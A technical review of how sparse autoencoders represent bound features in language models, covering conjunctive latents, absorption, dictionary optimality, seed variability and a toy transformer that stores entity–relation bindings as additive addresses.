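A model may store Alice and Paris along separate directions, and an SAE trained on its activations may still learn a single latent for Alice-with-Paris. In experiments where the true features are known, SAEs learn such latents, sometimes because the combinations give a lower training loss and sometimes because training stops at a poor solution.

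### The price of two latents

A conjunctive latent lowers the L1 penalty whenever two perpendicular features appear together, as it does for the additive addresses described above. If the features have strengths $a$ and $b$, the total activation falls from $a + b$ to $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. But the conjunctive latent has a fixed direction, so it reconstructs the pair exactly only if the ratio of $a$ to $b$ never changes.

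A latent for a pair must also reduce the total loss more than the same latent would if used for another feature. With the loss $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and features of strength 1, adding a latent for a pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, if the dictionary already has both factors. Adding a latent for a feature that has none lowers it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The pair must therefore be about 16 times as common as the other feature for its latent to reduce the loss more. Conjunctive latents should be more likely in wide dictionaries, where few common features lack a latent.

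A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so its incentive to learn pair latents is different. Replacing two active latents with one pair latent frees one of the $k$ places, which reduces the reconstruction error only if the vector contains something else that another latent can reconstruct.

### Composed features in two dimensions

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs learn combinations of features. Each input contained one feature from $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and one from $\{y_1, y_2\}$, and the four possible pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the inputs to two dimensions, placing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the compressed vectors with various learning rates and L1 penalties.

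When the two features in an input always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned directions between the axes, each of which stands for a pair of features. Of five runs at one setting, only one found even a single original feature. When the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, which surprised the researchers.

The L1 penalty is lower for pairs in both cases. Four latents along the axes reconstruct a vector $(\pm a, \pm b)$ with a total activation of $a + b$, while four latents along the diagonals reconstruct it with $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$. With equal strengths, the total averages 1 for the axes and 0.71 for the diagonals. With independent strengths, it averages 1 for the axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, a difference of only 6%.

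Commenters on the post disagreed about whether this was a failure. One argued that the SAE's training data contain no information about the basis the experimenters had in mind, so finding four workable directions is a success. Another pointed out that with equal strengths all the data lie on the diagonals, and Anders conceded that the true features of that dataset were not the ones he had intended. The objection is weaker for independent strengths, because the compressed vectors then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. Those data do contain information about the original basis, even though the L1 penalty favors a different one.

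In a further test, 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More SAEs then learned the original features, but not reliably. The objective is unlikely to explain the remaining failures, because the axes now have a lower average sparsity penalty than the diagonals. The same calculation, assuming perfect reconstruction, gives 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals. The SAEs that still learned pairs had probably settled in a local optimum. Demian Till, whose earlier argument prompted the experiment, made a similar observation about the equal-strength runs, where few SAEs came close to the best solution of their own objective.

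Anders and colleagues also tried penalising similarity between the learned directions, without success. The diagonals are as far apart as the axes, so the penalty is the same for both solutions.

The main limitation of this toy model is its size. Two sets of two features give four features and four pairs, so an SAE needs no more latents to learn the pairs than to learn the features. With larger sets, the pairs far outnumber the features. The researchers expect SAEs to recover the original features once each pair is rare, but they did not test this.

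### Absorption under a hierarchy

The sparsity penalty has a different effect when one feature implies another. Every elephant is an animal, so a vector for an elephant contains both an animal direction $f_1$ and an elephant direction $f_2$, while the vector for any other animal contains $f_1$ alone. Assume that these are perpendicular unit vectors, and let $\delta$ measure how far the elephant latent has taken over the animal direction:

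$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle f_1 - \delta f_2,\, x\rangle\big), \quad d_1 = f_1$$

$$z_2 = \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\langle f_2,\, x\rangle\big), \quad d_2 = \frac{f_2 + \delta f_1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of a latent and $d_i$ its direction. For a cat, $x = f_1$, so only the animal latent fires and the reconstruction is exact. For an elephant, $x = f_1 + f_2$ and the reconstruction is

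$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is exact for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. But the total activation for an elephant is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. The L1 penalty therefore pushes the SAE all the way to $\delta = 1$, where the "animal" latent no longer fires for elephants. Since the reconstruction doesn't change, neither variance explained nor a substitution test would reveal the problem. In a TopK SAE the number of active latents drops only when absorption is complete, so the incentive is a freed place at the end and not a steady pull.

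Chanin and colleagues documented absorption in language models in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letters of words because the right answer is easy to check. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S but failed to fire on "short", where a more specific latent fired instead. Absorption has persisted through several changes in SAE design. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) evaluated SAEs trained on visual data, including types that impose a hierarchy. They found both hard absorption and soft absorption, in which the general latent weakens as the specific one gets stronger. Soft absorption would be especially harmful to graded latents, because the general latent's value would then depend on which specific latent is active.

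Bindings also create hierarchies. Alice-with-Paris implies Alice, so a dictionary with latents for both is open to absorption. Suppose 60 of 100 Alice sentences mention Paris, and the conjunctive latent absorbs "Alice" in all of them. The "Alice" latent then fires on only the other 40, for an F1 of 0.57 at detecting Alice. The conjunctive latent fires on the 60 Paris sentences and has an F1 of 0.75, so it would be selected as the best single detector of Alice, although the two latents together detect her perfectly. Someone who checked only the "Alice" latent would miss the 60 Paris sentences, and turning that latent down in any of them would do nothing.

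### Which dictionaries can be optimal

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks more generally which sets of latents can coexist at an optimum. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty and non-negative activations, optimized for each vector without the restriction of an encoder. If a dictionary is a local optimum, no small change to the activations can lower the loss, which limits how latents can relate to each other.

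For two latents whose smallest activation is 0, the condition reduces to a range. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $\mu_2$ the mean activation of latent 2. Then

$$-\cos\theta \;\in\; \left[\, \min_{z_1 = 0} \frac{z_2}{\mu_2} - 1,\;\; \max_{z_1 = 0} \frac{z_2}{\mu_2} - 1 \,\right]$$

where the minimum and maximum are over the examples on which latent 1 is off. If latent 2 still covers its full range on those examples, the condition is easy to meet. Independent sparse features therefore pass, and so would separate latents for people and cities if people and cities occurred independently.

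A hierarchy of features fails this condition. Let latent 1 stand for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so both ends of the range equal $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. Feature splitting avoids this by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed. Absorption avoids it by turning "dog" into "any dog without its own latent". In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive, which the objective can keep stable.

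This matters most for stored facts. If a training set mentions the Eiffel Tower only together with Paris, "Eiffel Tower" implies "Paris" just as "labrador" implies "dog", and an optimal dictionary can't keep both as separate, fully active latents. In-context facts are less affected if people and cities appear in many combinations.

The theory also implies that a feature without its own latent can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each latent is off. But if "labrador" has no latent, an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the model's dog and labrador directions are perpendicular. A latent's direction can therefore contain a component that the model represents separately.

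Widening the dictionary strengthens the pressure toward latents that represent combinations. When two latents fire for one vector, a single latent aligned with that vector could reconstruct it with less total activation. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, there is an optimal solution in which each data point has its own latent, except that points on the same ray from the SAE's bias can share one. If the vectors contain only addresses, a sufficiently wide SAE should therefore favor conjunctive latents for the additive code.

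In the tests so far, an SAE for layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2 satisfied the condition on latents for its training text, with no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. It violated the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active on the French pages every time a latent for "as" or "like" was. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the latents to match the model's own features, since a dictionary that has split or absorbed a hierarchy also satisfies them.

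### Recovering several features at once

Identifiability results give conditions under which training must lead to the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simple SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, with no biases and no L1 penalty. If the model's directions form certain regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or triangles, an optimal SAE learns exactly those directions, though its activations can still be wrong.

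In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and their directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. The SAE's encoder takes the inner product of the combined vector with each direction. Interference from the other two features reduces the readings to 0.3, 0 and $-0.3$, so after the ReLU only the first feature remains, at less than half its true strength. A better encoder would help only partly, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector, and no method could recover the true strengths from that vector alone.

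Cui and colleagues prove full and unique recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. This guarantee doesn't cover factor latents for a binding, because the entity and attribute latents have to be active together. Conjunctive latents fit it better, since a vector that holds one fact needs only one active latent.

### New combinations of known factors

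For joint reading, factor latents must also work in combinations that were absent from the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with synthetic data. Each vector was a random linear mixture of a few active factors. In training, factor 1 appeared only with factors from the first half of the list, and in the test it appeared only with factors from the second half. The training data included every factor, but not these combinations.

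The main score is the correlation between each true factor and the latent matched to it, averaged over factors. An oracle given the true directions, which optimized the sparse activations for each vector separately, scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations for every number of factors from 50 to 10,000. A classifier using the oracle's activations was about 97% accurate on new combinations. The problem was therefore solvable despite superposition. The SAEs' scores, however, levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5 even on familiar combinations, and were usually lower on new ones.

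To test whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary limited recovery, the researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with the oracle's search procedure. Scores barely improved, reaching only about 0.15 to 0.4. A classical method that alternates between finding activations and updating the dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The researchers conclude that the SAE's dictionary directions limit recovery more than its encoder does.

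With 100 factors, the TopK SAE was an exception. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its dictionary supported a score of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the latents its encoder selected were correct, so the encoder was a large part of the problem.

Results with many factors need more caution because the training sets were small. With 5,000 factors, ten active at a time and 5,000 training vectors, each factor appears only about ten times. The classical method also failed at that size. In a smaller test with 100 factors, ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between about 0.35 and 0.45 even as the training set grew to 100,000 vectors. This is better evidence that more data alone won't fix the failure, but the test was on a far smaller scale than a language model.

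Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared methods on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Classifiers trained on the classical method's activations averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These datasets held no combinations out of training, so the comparison doesn't show whether SAEs fail on new combinations in language models. The synthetic test doesn't directly test binding either, because its factors add up and have no roles. But if factor latents are unreliable in new combinations, someone reading them together can't trust the binding they infer.

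### Latents made of other latents

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to look for signs of composition in the dictionary itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions learned by a 49,152-latent SAE trained on GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

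A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test such decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the wrong options were random latents, so the model did not have to tell Einstein from another German physicist.

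The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Much of a typical latent therefore remains unexplained, and the unexplained part of the Einstein latent may include something specific to Einstein that general concepts don't capture. Composition still plausibly explains part of a latent, especially since the meta-latents resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

The Einstein latent also shows how an SAE can bundle an entity with stored attributes. Whenever it fires, it adds a "German" component to the reconstruction, and it would do so even if the prompt made Einstein a French plumber. Other latents would then have to correct for that component and supply the attributes given in the prompt. A latent like this is useful for detecting Einstein but doesn't reliably show which attributes the prompt gives him.

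Larger SAEs recombine some of what smaller ones contain, but they also capture new information. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some latents improved it, so they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others duplicated existing latents and worked only as replacements for them. Some of these replacements resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a blue-square latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". A new narrow latent in a wide SAE can therefore capture new information, split an existing latent or combine several, and its label alone doesn't show which.

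### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If SAEs recovered a unique set of features, they should learn the same features from different random initialisations. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs one to one and counted a match as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

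In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. In Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable, so interpretability alone does not show that a latent would appear in another training run.

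SAEs with larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap for smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

Retraining with new seeds is an easy first check on a conjunctive latent. If one run produces a latent for Alice-with-Paris and the next produces separate latents for Alice and Paris, the form of the binding depends on the training run. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every run trains on the same frequent pairs, and the training objective favors giving those pairs their own latents.

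### Frequent pairs and new pairs

A conjunctive latent may therefore reflect a common pair in the SAE's training data rather than a unit the model uses. Rare pairs may never get a latent, and a pair absent from that data can't have one.

If the factor latents still work, they can represent a new pair. A dictionary that contains only pairs can miss the new pair or misrepresent it. Suppose the model adds perpendicular unit vectors for Alice and Rome, and the SAE has latents for Alice-with-Paris and Bob-with-Rome but none for Alice-with-Rome. Each of the two existing latents matches half of the new pair. An encoder with a high threshold would activate neither. A TopK encoder selects the highest-scoring latents even when their scores are low, so it could activate both, falsely indicating that Alice is bound to Paris and Bob to Rome. Even with the best activations, those two latents would leave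 half of the vector's squared length unexplained.

A test set with only familiar pairs would miss this failure. A better design withholds some pairs from the SAE's training data but keeps both members of each pair common there. It should also check that the language model answers correctly about the withheld pairs, because otherwise the model, rather than the SAE, might be causing the failure.

Defenders of split latents can argue that a narrower latent may still be correct. A dictionary with separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in base64 describes the data in more detail than one with a single base64 latent, and the model may process the three differently. Likewise, a model that has seen "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" together thousands of times may well treat the pair as a unit. Leask and colleagues themselves conclude that SAEs of different sizes offer different levels of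 detail, and that the right size depends on the task.

This reply is reasonable for a particular latent if the model responds to the pair in a way that the pair's parts don't predict. An experimenter could add the "Alice" direction, the "Paris" direction and both together, then compare how these and the Alice-with-Paris latent change the model's answers. If adding both parts has the same effect as the conjunctive latent, the latent describes the activation correctly but gives no evidence of a separate unit. If the latent has an effect of its own, the finer description captures something that the factor latents don't.

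## A toy transformer that stores each binding as an additive address

Researchers chose the features in the synthetic tests above. A trained model learns its own features, so judging an SAE on them requires first working out how the model stores its bindings. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, works this out for a small transformer that solves a binding task perfectly. *Investigating Relational Composition*, by a member of the same project, describes the circuit and the SAE experiments in detail.

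*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives evidence that language models bind entities to attributes using vectors called binding IDs. The project then investigated how a model constructs these vectors.

### The task

Each prompt contains five to eight facts followed by a question. A fact is an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, such as "Alice lives-in Paris ,". The question is a relation and an entity, as in "lives-in Alice ?", and the model must return the second entity of the matching fact. In this example, "Alice" and "lives-in" form the address and "Paris" is the payload.

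The question deliberately reverses the order of entity and relation. Transformers easily learn induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict what followed it. If the question repeated "Alice lives-in", an induction head would predict "Paris" with little need for binding.

The transformer has two layers with two attention heads each, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no perceptron layers. The researchers trained it on 16 million synthetic examples until it reached 100% accuracy on validation and test data, and analysed it on 8,000 held-out prompts.

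The paper reports 1,000 entity–relation pairs and 100 possible payloads, but not the number of entities and relations separately. If first and second entities come from the same list, there are 100 entities and 10 relations. The calculations below assume this split and treat all pairs as equally common.

### One head for the address, one for the payload

Before the first layer (layer 0), the vector at a comma contains no information about the fact just before it. A linear probe for the payload is right 1.13% of the time, about the same as guessing among 100 options. After layer 0, the same kind of probe is right 100% of the time.

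The two heads in layer 0 bring in different parts of the fact. Probes on the output of one head, which we call the address head, identify the entity, the relation and the full pair with 100% accuracy, but the payload with 0.0% accuracy. Probes on the output of the other, the payload head, identify the payload with 100% accuracy. At the question mark, probes on the address head's output also identify the entity and relation in the question with 100% accuracy.

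Each comma's vector therefore holds one complete fact, as joint reading requires. The model doesn't need a binding ID to link Alice's token to Paris's, because the comma's vector contains information about both.

### Why the address is a sum

Probe accuracy can't show whether the model adds an entity vector to a relation vector or stores an unrelated vector for each pair. The researchers therefore averaged the address head's output over all commas with the same pair, which gave 1,000 mean vectors, and fitted the additive code $\mu + u_e + v_r$ to them. It explained 99.8% of the variance between the means. With 1,000 unrelated random vectors, it would explain only about 11%, because the fit has 108 degrees of freedom per coordinate and the means have 999. The cosine similarity between actual and predicted means averaged 0.9996, with a minimum of 0.9921, but these similarities are less informative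 than the variance explained because the shared vector $\mu$ raises all of them.

The model's architecture makes this result less surprising. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens:

$$z = \sum_j \alpha_j W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, $W_V$ is a fixed matrix and the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1. In layer 0, each $x_j$ still describes only its own token and position. The head can therefore mix entity and relation only by changing the weights. If a comma always gives its entity one fixed weight and its relation another, the address must be additive, and an arbitrary table of 1,000 vectors was never a realistic possibility for this head.

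The fit also describes averaged activations, and averaging removes anything that varies between two appearances of the same pair, such as the fact's position in the prompt. Single activations may therefore contain more than an entity and a relation.

### Matching the question to a fact

Layer 1 has to find the comma whose address matches the question. An attention head does this by computing a query vector at the question mark and a key vector at each earlier token, then giving more weight to tokens whose keys have a large inner product with the query.

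In both layer 1 heads, the correct comma scored higher than every other comma in 100% of test prompts. Its average margin over the highest-scoring wrong comma was 103.2 in one head and 102.5 in the other. A control paired one head's queries with the other head's keys, a combination that never occurs in the model. With these mismatched pairs, the correct comma scored highest at close to the chance rate.

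Before turning scores into weights, attention normally divides them by the square root of the head's width. With two heads in a 256-dimensional model, each head is normally 128 wide, so a margin of 103 shrinks to about 9. The correct comma would then get roughly 9,000 times the weight of the next-highest-scoring position. The head copies the payload from that comma to the question mark, and the model outputs it as the answer.

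With an additive address, the score can add one term for a matching entity and another for a matching relation, as a linear probe on an additive code does, if the query and key matrices preserve both kinds of match without mixing them. When the question is where Alice lives, the fact about her home gets both terms, and a fact about her workplace gets only the entity term. The model can therefore select an entity-relation pair without having a direction for that pair.

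Most prompts are easier than this. If the facts are drawn at random, another fact shares the question's entity in only about 4% of prompts with five facts and 7% of prompts with eight. In the rest, matching the entity alone would be enough. The average margin therefore mostly reflects the easy prompts, but perfect accuracy means the model also answers the hard ones correctly, and there should be several hundred of those among the 8,000 test prompts.

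### Moving an address to another fact

The probes and attention scores are correlational, so the researchers also intervened on the addresses. They took a distractor, a comma that ends a fact the question doesn't ask about, and replaced its address with one that matches the question. For example, London's comma could receive the address for Alice and "lives in". This change alone left the model uncertain between the two payloads, as expected if both commas now match the question and share the attention.

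When the researchers also corrupted the address at the original comma, the answer changed to the distractor's payload. The average logit difference between the two answers went from $-24.46$, strongly favoring the original payload, to $+24.49$, favoring the distractor's, so the moved address worked about as well as the original had.

This tests binding better than importing a new word into a prompt, because the new answer was already in the prompt and the payload head's outputs stayed in place. Only the answer's address changed. But the patches replaced the whole address, so they didn't test whether the model uses entity and relation as separate parts. If it does, adding $u_{\text{Alice}} - u_{\text{Bob}}$ to the address of "Bob lives in London" should make London the answer about Alice while leaving the relation unchanged.

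### What the SAEs recovered

The researchers trained two BatchTopK SAEs, each with 1,024 latents and an average of $k = 8$ active latents per vector. One reconstructs the address head's output at commas, before the matrix that writes it to the residual stream, and the other reconstructs the residual stream at commas after layer 0. They evaluated both SAEs after a million training steps.

| Site | Variance explained | Target class | Best-F1 |
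|---|---|---|---|
| address head | about 0.999 | entity | 0.585 |
| address head | about 0.999 | relation | 0.778 |
| residual stream | about 0.997 | payload | 0.958 |
| residual stream | about 0.997 | full address | 0.195 |

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the SAE reconstructions preserve full task accuracy. The reconstructions therefore retain the addresses the model needs to find the right fact, and any failure to represent those addresses is in the individual latents.

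At the address head, the researchers found partial latents for entities and relations but no set with one clean latent per address. In the residual stream, the payload latents were nearly perfect and the address latents were much worse, although a linear probe on the same activations identified the full address with 100% accuracy.

### Entangled bindings

At the address head, the vector contains an entity and a relation. The residual stream adds the payload and everything else at the comma:

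$$x = c + W_0(\mu + u_e + v_r) + W_1 p$$

Here $c$ is the comma's original vector, $p$ is the payload head's output, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the matrices the two heads use to write to the stream. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that channels like these can overlap, with no clear geometric boundary between them.

The overlap does not have to destroy information. Under the additive code, 100 entities vary along at most 99 dimensions, 10 relations along at most 9, and 100 payloads along at most 99. The total is at most 207 dimensions in a 256-dimensional stream, so the three parts can remain linearly independent, and the probe result shows that the address is still readable. But an SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not its latents keep the three parts separate.

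The result can be an entangled binding, whose parts share latents so that nobody can read or change one part alone. For example, one latent might fire when the entity is Alice or Bob and the relation is one of five. Another might fire when the entity is Alice or Carol and the relation is in another set that overlaps the first. If both are active, the entity is Alice and the relation is one that belongs to both sets. With enough such latents, the active set identifies every address. But no single latent means "Alice", and turning one down at Alice's comma weakens the evidence for both her name and the relation.

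An SAE's encoder can form such a latent by thresholding a sum, whether the address is additive or conjunctive.

This may not have happened to the payload because there are fewer ways to divide it among latents. Each comma carries exactly one of 100 payload values, so the obvious solution is one latent per value. The dictionary could represent addresses with 110 factor latents, 1,000 conjunctive latents or many mixtures in between, and its 1,024 latents are enough for most of these options. There are up to 100,000 combinations of payload and address, which are too many for this dictionary and too rare to be worth their own latents.

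The scores are weaker evidence that moving from the head to the stream caused the entanglement, because 0.585 and 0.778 are for factors, while 0.195 is for full addresses. A large drop would appear even if both SAEs represented the address in the same way.

### What a score of 0.195 can mean

*Investigating Relational Composition* compares the 0.195 with the probe's 100%, but not with the score of a perfectly factored dictionary, which would also be low. A perfect "Alice" latent fires on all ten of Alice's addresses, so it scores only 0.18 on any one of them, just as the one in the earlier example did on Alice with Paris.

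A perfect relation latent scores lower, about 0.02, because it fires on 100 addresses. A dictionary with a perfect latent for every entity and every relation would therefore score 0.18 on full addresses, slightly below the residual-stream SAE.

The table gives the calculated scores of three hypothetical dictionaries. In the third, each latent fires for two entities with any of five relations, and the latents together cover every address once.

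| Dictionary | Latents | Entity | Relation | Full address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one latent per entity and per relation | 110 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| one latent per address | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| one latent per block of two entities and five relations | 100 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The first and third dictionaries have the same score on full addresses, although one separates the factors perfectly and the other mixes them. Any latent that fires on exactly ten addresses scores 0.18 on each of them, whatever the ten have in common. A dictionary with perfect latents for 195 addresses and none for the other 805 would score 0.195. So we can conclude from the SAE's score that it lacks a clean latent for most addresses, but not whether it factored them well, mixed them or missed most of them.

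The ceiling of 0.18 depends on the assumed split of 100 entities and 10 relations. In general, the ceiling is $2/(n_R + 1)$, where $n_R$ is the number of relations. With 50 entities and 20 relations, a perfect entity latent would score only about 0.10 on an address.

### The factor scores are stronger evidence

The scores at the address head do not have this problem, since perfect factor latents would score 1 on both entities and relations. The SAE scored 0.585 on entities and 0.778 on relations, so it did not cleanly learn the code the model uses. It also did not learn purely conjunctive latents, which would have scored 0.18 and 0.02.

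An SAE could have separated the factors perfectly. The 110 component vectors can be linearly independent in a 128-dimensional head, which would let an encoder read each factor without interference from the others. Two active latents would then reconstruct almost everything in the 1,000 mean addresses. Superposition therefore did not make mixing the factors unavoidable, and the SAE's objective, settings or training are more likely causes.

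An F1 of 0.585 could reflect different kinds of failure. An entity latent with perfect precision would have that score if it fired on 41% of the entity's facts. This could happen if narrower latents fired on the rest, as in splitting or absorption, and a researcher could then recover Alice by grouping several latents. A latent with perfect recall would have the same score if 59% of its firings were for other entities, so even a latent strongly associated with Alice would often indicate the wrong entity.

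The score also depends on how much activation counts as firing. The "Alice" latent might be strongly active for Alice and faintly active for a few other names. Counting any positive activation would make the faint ones errors, while a higher threshold could give the same latent a perfect F1. Faint activations could well occur here, because $k = 8$ and each address has only two factors.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect. If every factor had a perfect latent, but each vector also activated six unnecessary latents, spread evenly over all 1,024, entity latents would have an F1 of about 0.78 and relation latents about 0.97. Entity latents would score lower because each entity is present in only 1% of facts, so a few false firings make up a larger share of its latent's firings. The real scores are also lower for entities than for relations, but both are below these estimates, so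 stray firings at this even rate can't explain the whole shortfall. Uneven ones might explain more of it.

### Too many active latents

Surplus activations can also distort the latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested SAEs whose average number of active latents (L0) differed from the average number of features active at once. The toy data had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 18, they learned many correct latents but also some that mixed features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

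The address has two factors, so $k = 8$ is four times the number needed at the address head. The residual stream has three factors, counting the payload. Position or other context may add a few more, but probably not enough to justify eight latents at the head. The imperfect factor scores could therefore be due to a poor choice of $k$ rather than a limitation of SAEs on additive addresses.

Retraining with different values of $k$ would test this with little compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE that started with too many active latents could still learn the right features if L0 fell to the correct value during training, but one that started with too few did not fully recover when L0 rose. One experiment would be to lower $k$ from 8 to about 2 at the head and 3 in the stream. If the entity and relation scores then rose close to 1, the original $k$ would explain why they had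 been lower.

Setting $k$ below the true number would create a different problem. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy data, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true features limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so training favored the wrong dictionary. Low reconstruction error therefore can't be used to choose $k$. They suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions, which needs no labels and was lowest at the correct L0 in their toy data. They recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong settings, because the minimum can be broad on language models.

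That result may not carry over exactly, because it came from SAEs with as many latents as true features. The SAE at the address head had 1,024 latents for 110 factors, so it could still give pairs their own latents even at the correct $k$.

### A dictionary slightly too small for every pair

The dictionary's size also limits the score on full addresses. The SAE has 1,024 latents, which is enough at the address head to give each of the 1,000 addresses its own. In the residual stream, it would also need 100 latents for the payloads, for a total of 1,100, so it can't have a separate latent for every address and every payload.

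This shortage is too small to explain a score of 0.195. If 100 latents represent payloads, 924 remain for the 1,000 addresses. If 848 addresses each have their own latent and the other 152 share latents in pairs, the average best-F1 is about 0.95. A fully factored dictionary would need only 210 latents, 110 for addresses and 100 for payloads, leaving 814 unused.

A larger dictionary could change the result. Wide SAEs tend to favor conjunctive latents, so one with 2,048 latents might score much higher on full addresses on the same transformer. It might also score lower on entities and relations if pair latents replaced the general ones. Results from a single dictionary size are therefore weak evidence about what SAEs in general can recover from this model.

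### How far the result goes

The researchers call the SAE results less clear than the circuit analysis, and describe them as a small example of the concern about dark matter rather than a full case of it. They say their main limitation is the use of a toy model, and suggest studying larger language models next.

The SAEs clearly fail the conjunctive criterion, one of the three for capturing a binding, at least in the residual stream. It is still unclear whether they meet the joint reading criterion. The imperfect factor latents make joint reading less reliable, but a small group of latents might still identify every address. One could test this directly by predicting the entity and relation from a few chosen latents at each comma and counting how often both are right. It is also unclear whether the SAEs meet the editing criterion, because the patches replaced the address head's whole output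 rather than the activations of particular latents.

The result is also limited because the transformer has no perceptron layers. Without them, layer 0 could do little except add the entity and the relation, so the experiment doesn't show that training favors additive addresses when other codes are available. Most language models have perceptrons that can turn a sum into a signal for a particular pair. An SAE trained on such a model might find conjunctive latents because the model itself uses conjunctive codes. Dai and colleagues study relational binding in pretrained models of this kind, where nobody knows the code in advance.

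## Toy transformers that store order in magnitudes or links in a maze

Small transformers can also learn codes other than the additive address. A transformer trained to copy two tokens stores their order in the magnitudes of their vectors, and an SAE trained on it has a latent whose value tracks those magnitudes. SAEs trained on maze-solving transformers learn a latent for each opening between two cells.

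### Order as a difference in strength

The transformer in *Order by Scale* reads two tokens and has to output them in the same order. It compresses the pair into a single vector, which must encode both the tokens and their order.

Theory had suggested additive matrix binding, but the researchers report a weighted sum. For example, let the tokens 4 and 9 have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3:

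$$\text{4 then 9:}\quad 0.7\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(0,1) = (0.7,\ 0.3)$$

$$\text{9 then 4:}\quad 0.7\,(0,1) + 0.3\,(1,0) = (0.3,\ 0.7)$$

With equal weights, both orders would give $(0.5, 0.5)$. Additive matrix binding could use four coordinates, two for each position, and would give $(1,0,0,1)$ for one order and $(0,1,1,0)$ for the other.

Exchanging 0.7 and 0.3 in the weighted sum reverses the order, but changing $(1,0,0,1)$ to $(0.3,0,0,0.7)$ in the four-coordinate code still leaves 4 in first place. So if changing only the strengths reverses the output, this is evidence for a magnitude code.

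A single attention head produces such a code naturally, because it applies the same matrix to every token it reads. Suppose the head gives the first token a weight of $\alpha$ and the second $1-\alpha$, and each token's vector $t$ has a position vector $p$ added to it. For the order $a$, $b$ the head outputs

$$W\big[\alpha\, t_a + (1-\alpha)\, t_b\big] + W\big[\alpha\, p_1 + (1-\alpha)\, p_2\big]$$

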